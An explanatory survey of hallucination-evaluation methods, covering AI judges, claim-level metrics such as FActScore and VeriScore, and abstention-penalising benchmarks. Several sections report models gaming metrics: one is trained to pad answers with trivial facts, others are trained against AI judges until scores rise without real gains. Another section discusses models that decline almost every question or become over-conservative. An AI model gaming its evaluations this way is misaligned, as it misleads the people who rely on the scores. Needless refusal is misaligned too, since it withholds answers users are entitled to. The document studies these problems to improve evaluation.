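An entailment model is a classifier trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. Some researchers use one instead of an AI judge because it is cheaper to run and needs no prompt. Valjakka and colleagues used a version of T5-11B to estimate the probability that each answer followed from the reference. They labelled the answer a hallucination if that probability was below 0.5.

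The model flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinations and missed six real ones. Depending on the answering model, 98% to 99% of its errors were false positives. Its kappa never exceeded 0.053. One likely reason for the false positives is that a short reference supports very little when read without the question. For example, the word "Melbourne" does not establish that any river flows through the city, so a correct answer saying that one does can fail the test.

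Adjusting the threshold helped only partly. At the best value, 0.01 for all three answering models, kappa ranged from 0.217 to 0.395. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did little better, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.49 after similar tuning. These results do not show that entailment models are poor labellers in general, because an entailment model given a full document has much more information to judge from.

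### Shorter answers can look more truthful

Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether additions cause false positives. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the answer to the question. It could not add, reorder or rewrite any words. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer went from 48.4 words to 15.6.

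With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. The label changed from "hallucination" to "sound" in 45 pairs and the other way in four. Additions were therefore a major cause of the false positives, although the 32 shortened answers it still flagged must have had some other problem.

A mitigation method can appear to reduce hallucination just by shortening answers, if the judge then wrongly flags fewer of them. These results suggest that the effect could be large with a faithfulness judge, though the study did not test any mitigation methods. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the judge flags 97% of those and flags sound answers at the rates above. A method that cut the additions from every answer without correcting any wrong ones would lower the reported hallucination rate from 71% to 53%.

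Shortening answers can also actually reduce hallucination, because some of the deleted details may be false. To separate the two effects, researchers could label both sets of answers for factual correctness. They could also shorten the unmodified model's answers to the same length, similar to the truncation baseline for captions.

Some judges have the opposite bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of question answering about statutes, an AI judge and human raters disagreed on 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers. Nearly all of these were answers that people accepted and the judge rejected (10.8% of all answers), sometimes because they were accurate but not specific enough. With that judge, a method that shortened answers could seem to make a model worse.

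### Limits of the study

The answering models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and all questions were in English with short reference answers. Stronger models may add fewer false details, which would make the choice of criterion matter even more, but the study did not test this.

The results may also be less reliable for longer answers. The three judges that agreed most with the human annotator under the factual-correctness prompt disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Another 258 answers were cut off at the length limit, and the judges disagreed with the annotator on 20% to 23% of those.

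The comparison also depends heavily on one annotator's labels, because the second annotator's were used only to measure agreement. Some of the disagreement on long answers could therefore come from the first annotator's mistakes. The annotators did not record how often they consulted outside sources, so it is unknown how often the reference was enough.

### When faithfulness is the right criterion

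In some tasks, adding true information is an error. For example, a summary of a contract should not include a clause that is common in such contracts but absent from that one.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of task. Each model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and instructions to use only the document. A response counts as accurate if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. Unlike the single word "Melbourne", this reference is long enough to answer the request.

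Short answers can still raise the score unfairly. A model asked why a company's revenue had fallen could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the reply gives no reasons. Jacovi and colleagues therefore use AI judges to identify responses that do not address the request, and count those responses as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter is lenient because it disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it.

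### Other sources of error in AI judges

Small changes to a prompt can alter a judge's labels even when the criterion stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on responses that people had already labelled. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of the responses that were not fully supported. With the prompt that led it to accept 98%, it was still 84% accurate, because most of the responses were fully supported. With the prompt the researchers chose, accuracy was lower, at 81%, but GPT-4o accepted only 32% of the responses that were not fully supported.

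The newer version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges and a slightly modified prompt. The reported figures imply that, with the new wording, GPT-5 accepted 32% of unsupported responses instead of 72%, but rejected 27% of sound responses instead of 7%. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the documents and requests are the same.

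AI judges can agree well with people when both follow the same clear rules. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, gave human graders the same criteria as its judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge and the human graders agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, with a kappa of 0.793. But a list item is easier to grade than a paragraph with several claims.

Less clear-cut categories cause more disagreement. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model. An expert and the judge disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it, which is also the difference between the two criteria. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement also varied by annotator. Three AI judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with another on 90% to 95%, but the two annotators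 labelled different samples.

Jacovi and colleagues average the scores of several judges because they found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. But judges don't always favour their own answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which tests answers based on retrieved documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, while two other judges ranked it first. A majority vote of the three judges was sometimes less accurate than the best single judge.

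In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov et al. (2026) argue that much of AI judges' apparent preference for their own answers comes from uncertainty about which answer is better. In earlier experiments, judges often chose their own answer over a better one from another model. But a judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at recognising the better answer. As a control, Roytburg et al. replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model. Judges chose the replacement nearly as often as they had chosen their own, which accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

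Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more often than comparable answers by other models. The judges in these experiments decided which of two answers was better, so the results do not directly measure bias in hallucination labels.

An AI judge's grades can change when its provider updates the model, and the provider may also withdraw it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One of the judges became unavailable during the study. Averaging repeated grades from the same judge made them more consistent but did not bring them closer to human grades.

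Newer judges are not always better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three judge upgrades on research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. Rewording the prompt only partly fixed this problem, which did not appear when the model reviewed code.

A stricter or more lenient judge would change a hallucination rate in the same way, although neither study concerns hallucination. Both recommend rescoring a fixed set of examples whenever the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

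## Long and conversational answers: claims, relevance and corrections

A short biography can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false. A single "hallucinated" label for the whole answer would not distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is entirely invented, so researchers usually score each claim in a long answer separately.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known metric of this kind. It takes three steps:

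1. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each state one thing.
2. A person or a model checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. The score is the share of facts that the source supports.

**FActScore = supported facts / all facts**, averaged over the answers that the model did not decline to give.

In the original test, three models wrote biographies of 183 people and human checkers graded them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Those models are now out of date, but researchers still use the method. Facts late in an answer were more often wrong, just as objects named late in a caption are, so stopping early tends to raise the score.

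### Raising the score without knowing more

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the source supports 12 of them, for a score of 60%. If the model adds ten trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", the score rises to 22/30, or 73%. If it instead leaves out its ten most specific claims, of which four were true, the score rises to 8/10, or 80%, even though the reader learns four fewer true things.

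In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to write biographies full of trivial facts, which raised its FActScore from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version that repeated easy facts in different words scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial facts.

Their remedy, also called CORE, selects which claims to check. It gives each claim a weight, −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the claim is true given only obvious statements such as "the subject is a person". A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. CORE picks the set with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. It also drops claims that the obvious statements already imply. With this filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%,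 the trivial ones 36.2%, the repetitive ones 21.9% and GPT-2's trivial ones 0.7%.

CORE does not penalize a model for leaving out hard facts. Doing so requires some measure of recall. VeriScore, a later metric that checks claims against web search results, measures recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a target *K* and capping the result at 1. *K* is the median number of claims that a group of models makes when answering questions of the same kind. This target is crude because any *K* supported claims earn full recall, whatever they are about. It also depends on which models are in the group. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the group could shift the F1 score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

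Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead draw up a list of facts that the answer should cover, taken from retrieved documents. An AI judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added together, give the fact's importance:

**weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all listed facts**

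Suppose the list has two central facts with an importance of 2 each and four minor ones with 0.5 each. An answer that covers only the central facts has a plain recall of 2/6, or 33%, but a weighted recall of 4/6, or 67%.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but three of the six models they tested had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the longest answers, had a recall of 44.4% and a precision of 28.6%.

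Importance matters for false claims too. In an answer with 30 claims, getting the most important one wrong lowers precision by only about three points. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, built a test from 6,733 queries by making small edits to the answers that removed or falsified the key information. Existing metrics tended to miss these edits, while metrics that weighted claims by importance detected them more reliably.

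### Errors in splitting and checking

Different methods of splitting the same text into claims give different scores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods to one fixed set of biographies and got different FActScores and different numbers of claims. With one method, the original text supported only 86% of the claims, so the rest were errors introduced by the splitting. Amatya and colleagues also found that VeriScore, run twice on the same answers, produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

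Splitting can also hide errors in how the facts fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one known for American football and the other for swimming. Each sentence matches what Wikipedia says about one of the two men, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although it describes a person who never existed.

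The source used to check claims can affect measured precision more than the choice of model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured a precision of 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on the 183 biographies when checking claims with web searches. Jafari and colleagues measured 8.0% for the same model and people when checking claims against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Most of the gap probably comes from true claims that the retrieved passages didn't mention. Amatya and colleagues found that precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the models changed, when they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web.

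To see how often the checker was wrong, two of these researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore agreed with their consensus 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The two researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held generally, a reported precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%.

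A checker can give an accurate total score while being unreliable on single claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a system built on a small LLaMA model did. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly to accept unsupported facts, while the LLaMA system's mistakes in each direction largely cancelled out. For text written by ChatGPT, the LLaMA system estimated a FActScore of 58.7%, almost the same as the human figure of 58.3%. The system is therefore accurate enough to rank models, but it makes too many errors on individual facts to show users which sentences to distrust.

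### Faithful answers that miss the question

Many chatbots search for documents first and then write an answer based on them. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating such systems, scores faithfulness and relevance separately. Its faithfulness score resembles FActScore, with the retrieved documents as the source:

**faithfulness = claims that the retrieved documents support / all claims in the answer**

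For answer relevance, a language model reads the answer and generates several questions that the answer could be responding to. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's actual question, measured as the cosine between numerical representations of their meanings.

Suppose someone asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the retrieved page says that it opens from Tuesday to Sunday and has a café. The answer "The museum has a café" is faithful to the page but irrelevant, because it answers a question about cafés. "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" is unfaithful, but it would get a high relevance score because the question it answers is almost identical to the user's. This kind of relevance score doesn't measure truth, so it is useful only alongside a faithfulness score.

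Search makes irrelevant answers more likely. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about, and Min and colleagues' human checkers marked more of its facts as irrelevant (about 16%) than as unsupported (about 12%). The human version of FActScore counted both as failures, but the automatic version only checks whether each fact is true or false. PerplexityAI's supported and unsupported sentences had citations at similar rates (36.0% and 37.6%), so a citation did not indicate accuracy.

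Irrelevance becomes a bigger problem when developers use a claim-level score to train a model. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was long and precise but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, averaged over six sets of questions.

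| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the best scores for precision and detail but the worst answers. Adding a relevance reward reduced precision only a little and made the answers slightly better than the original model's. An AI judge set the relevance reward by comparing whole answers, so it reflected general quality as well as whether the answers stayed on topic.

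Amatya and colleagues retested this method and four others on one base model, with much less training than in the original work. They scored long answers with VeriScore, then used an AI judge to discard claims that did not address the request. For every model that wrote at length, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. On the general requests, Chen and colleagues' method scored slightly above the base model before filtering (62.4% against 61.8%) and slightly below it afterwards (47.1% against 49.1%). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the reversal shows that off-topic claims can decide a close comparison.

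Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies because it shortened its answers so much that they averaged only 0.4 supported claims. On the general requests, its precision was either 10.1% or 78.1%, depending on whether answers with no claims counted as zero or were excluded. A precision score should therefore be reported with the number of claims and the share of answers with no claims.

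The relevance judge's labels matched those of the two human labellers on 86% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.62. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the true drop in precision is smaller than the reported one. Automatic relevance scores are therefore usable for comparing models, but they are too strict to measure exactly how much of an answer is irrelevant.

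### Hallucinations in real conversations

Most of these tests use questions that researchers wrote or selected. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* presents AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 real conversations between people and 25 language models from 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers, for a total of 800 answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 answers (31.4%) and in 163 conversations (40.8%). Among the hallucinated answers, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and nine with the context, for example by contradicting themselves. The rate reached 60% on mathematics and on questions about dates and times.

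The second category includes more than factual errors. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model explained what amphetamines are. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because it did not answer the request, although many developers would prefer this response to one that gave instructions.

The sample is less natural than its name suggests because it excludes conversations in other languages, unsafe requests, stories, code and anything longer than two exchanges. The rates also describe models from 2023, so they are more useful for testing detectors than for estimating how often current models hallucinate.

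The study asked six open models to act as detectors, without giving them examples or access to a search engine.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% |

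At this base rate, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 47.8%. Mistral-7B did worse than that, and three other detectors did only slightly better. The upper limit is below 100% because people disagree about which answers should be flagged. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators labelled, scoring one annotator's labels against another's gave an average F1 of 73.8%. The best detector scored about ten points lower. Combining several detectors by majority vote did not beat the best single one, probably because they often made the same mistakes.

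When the detectors could read the first exchange before judging the second answer, five of the six did slightly worse. Only Qwen-3-32B improved, to 64.3%. Llama-3.1-8B found more hallucinations but raised many more false alarms, and its precision fell from 54.4% to 39.5%.

### How errors carry over

The AuthenHallu counts suggest that errors may persist through a conversation. The 251 hallucinated answers occurred in 163 two-answer conversations, so both answers must have been hallucinated in 88 of them. If the two answers were independent, one would expect at most 39 such conversations. This does not prove that the first error caused the second, because some topics are harder than others and some of the 25 models are weaker, and either would also make errors cluster. A proper test would keep the model and the questions the same, replace the first answer with a corrected one, and count the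 errors in the second answer.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did something similar within single long answers by training Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to correct itself as it writes. The trained model made about 15.8 false claims per answer when the corrections stayed outside the answer, and 9.6 when each correction went into the text before the model continued. The total number of claims fell only from about 63 to 59, so the improvement did not come mainly from saying less. Having a correction in the text apparently made the model less likely to make false claims afterwards.

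Mistaken corrections also affected the text that followed. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case. It then repeatedly described the case and retracted what it had just written. About 3% of the answers failed in this way.

### Fixed, retracted and stable

Prasad and colleagues' system relies on probes of the model's internal states. It works as follows:

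1. One probe marks the separate claims in the answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. If that probability is at least 70%, the model must choose whether to keep the claim, correct it or retract it, and write a short passage that does so.
3. During training, two more probes grade the corrections and retractions, and their grades serve as the reward.
4. In use, the model can write 32 versions of each passage. The most common choice of action wins, and the probes pick the best version of it.

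Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, decided which claims were really false and whether each correction worked. Three rates describe the outcome:

- **Fixed rate** = false claims replaced with correct information / false claims that the detector flagged
- **Correct-retraction rate** = false claims properly withdrawn / false claims that the detector flagged
- **Stable rate** = true claims that the model kept / true claims that the detector flagged by mistake

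The table gives averages over three runs in which the corrections stayed outside the answer.

| | Original model | Trained, one version | Trained, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.2% | 16.5% | 22.9% |
| Correctly retracted | 12.9% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Stable | 37.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training made the model far better at dealing with its real errors, but the model also stopped keeping true claims when the detector flagged them. The reward was zero for a passage that kept the original claim and positive for any acceptable correction or retraction, so the model learned to correct or retract every flagged claim. This did limited damage because the detector raised only about 1.3 false alarms per answer. With a less precise detector, or in a field where most flagged claims are true, the same behavior could do more harm than good.

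The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, with corrections inserted in the text and the best of 32 versions selected. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 from the effect of earlier corrections on later text, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same detector achieved a reduction of about 31%.

The 58% includes the harm, since the formula counts every spoiled true claim as a new hallucination. But it lets successes cancel out that harm, and it treats fixed and withdrawn claims the same. Someone who needs the right date of a court ruling gains much more from a fix, while a clear withdrawal may be enough for someone checking a draft. The separate rates also help a developer see what to improve. A low fixed rate suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, and a low stable rate suggests that it changes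 true claims too easily when challenged.

These rates leave out the errors the detector missed, so they should be reported with its recall. In the runs shown in the table, the detector caught about 61% of the trained model's false claims. The best version therefore fixed only about 14% of all false claims and properly withdrew another 20%.

### Training against a detector

A model trained against a detector may learn to score well without becoming more truthful, which makes the score a poor measure of truthfulness. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training could therefore get a misleading score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own internal states.

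The precaution seems to have worked, at least over 360 training steps. The reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. The detector that flags false claims caught 62% of them before training and 61% after. This is weaker evidence, because the reward did not depend on evading that detector. Gemini also supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so any blind spot it has would affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce that risk. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written grades as the reward instead of the probes, and the model came to hallucinate more.

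Other work shows the measure failing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge's scores as the reward, and had a separate panel of judges grade the same answers. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A judge with 92% agreement reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the improvements that judge credited. Once a detector has supplied the reward, a rise in its score needs confirmation from people or from a judge not used in training.

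## Question answering: scoring wrong answers and refusals

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives zero points for both a wrong answer and a refusal to answer (or *abstention*). A model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday therefore scores higher by guessing, which earns a tenth of a point on average, than by saying "I don't know."

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a main reason hallucinations persist is that benchmarks reward guessing. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so these tests favour models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

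"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training on text leaves gaps that a model may fill by guessing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any later training to correct it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

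### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = **(p − t)/(1 − t)**

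Answering has a positive expected score only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 60% confidence, it loses 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty, which leaves ordinary accuracy.

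The rule helps only if the model's confidence is realistic. If a model is 80% confident in certain answers but gets only 60% of them right, it will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, is therefore worth reporting alongside a penalized score.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one short answer each. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. To make the questions hard, the writers kept only those that at least one of four OpenAI model responses got wrong.

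The benchmark's single-number score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted:

**F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)**

A guess raises the expected F score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F. This threshold is lower than the one Wei and colleagues give when they warn that the score always rewards a guess at least 50% likely to be right. GPT-4o had an F of 38.4%, so its expected score would have risen with any guess more than about 19% likely to be right.

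They suggest a fixed penalty instead, which avoids this loophole. The last two columns below show their results per 100 questions with penalties of 1 and 3.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
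| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −53.7 |

These models are long out of date, but their rankings show how much the penalty matters. Haiku answered the fewest questions correctly and ranks last by F, but it ranks first with a penalty of 3 because it declined three quarters of the questions. Every penalized score is negative, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked above all four.

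### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a larger test of the same kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions and three main scores:

- **Accuracy** = correct answers / all questions
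- **Hallucination rate** = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
- **Net score** = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The net score is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. The table gives results from autumn 2026, with the model's effort setting in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers / all questions |
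|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at most 77% | 59% | at least 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | – | 55% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at least 45% | 4% | at most about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | – | 4% | – |

Some of these figures are inferred. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Fable 5.2 a net score of 67. Since 79% of its responses were correct, this implies that 79 − 67 = 12% were wrong, which is 57% of the responses that were not correct. Fable 5.2 also holds the top three places for accuracy at different effort settings, the lowest at 77%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so Astra's accuracy should be at most 77%. The range for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from a news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination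 Rate*, in which Voss (2026) writes that the model had the lowest hallucination rate of any with an accuracy of at least 45%.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is the better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores highest of all models. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24.

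### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate divides by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the total number it was asked. Comparing two hypothetical models, each given 100 questions, shows the effect.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong / attempted | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% | 72 |
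| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 23% | 4 |

Model B gives twice as many wrong answers as model A, but its hallucination rate is a third of model A's. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not the chance that a user will receive a false answer. It is still useful, and has the advantage of staying the same when questions the model gets right are added or removed.

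The rate can rise because a model learns more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, for a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 10/15, or 67%, even though it makes no new errors.

This quirk also affects the firm's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and declines 9 earns 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 of these 15 points. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its score would fall to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0.

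### Declining everything

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds to everything else with "I don't know".

If a mitigation method made a model decline every question, the model's hallucination rate would also be zero. On the Intelligence Index, that model would earn 5 of the 15 points above, while a model that answered 45% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would earn 4.5.

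Something close to this may already happen with very small models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate on the older questions, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, judging by its name. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question, since a model that small cannot store many obscure facts.

A test can also fail to penalize unnecessary abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) evaluates a method that makes models abstain when they lack evidence. The paper reports hallucination rates of 0% to 4% on 50 varied items, but two of the three models also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. In a second test of 100 items, abstaining was always the right response, so a program that printed only "ABSTAIN" would have scored perfectly.

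### Prudence and over-conservativeness

To measure the cost of caution, one can check which questions a model stopped answering. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare a model's answers before and after training it to admit ignorance. Chakraborty and colleagues list both of their main metrics under desirability:

- **Prudence** = questions that the new model declines / all questions, counting only those that neither the old nor the new model answers correctly
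- **Over-conservativeness** = questions that the old model answered correctly and the new model declines / all questions that the old model answered correctly

Their honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

Suppose the old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training, the model declines 6 of the 60, so its over-conservativeness is 10%. Of the 40, it now gets 3 right and 12 wrong, and declines 25. Its prudence is 25/37, or 68%, and its honesty score is 79%. A model that always declines has a prudence and an over-conservativeness of 100%, and one that never declines has 0% for both, so each has an honesty score of 50%.

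The table gives some of their results for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Training to state confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Training on several sampled answers per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

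Accuracy alone would favour the original model. The last method has the best honesty score, but it declined 15.9% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, or about 12 of every 100 questions asked. The method that states confidence in words declined about 8 such questions per 100 and scored almost as well, so many users would probably prefer it. On a second dataset, the last method's over-conservativeness rose from 15.9% to 24.4%.

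Both metrics treat a correct answer as proof of knowledge. If the old model guessed correctly by luck, a new model that sensibly declines the question counts as over-conservative. The metrics also require a version of the model from before the mitigation, so they are better suited to testing a mitigation method than to comparing unrelated models.

### Accuracy against coverage

A curve of accuracy against *coverage*, the share of questions a model answers, can show the whole trade-off between the two instead of one point on it. To draw it, researchers rank the answers by confidence, withhold the least confident ones step by step, and plot the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. If the confidence scores are informative, accuracy rises as coverage falls.

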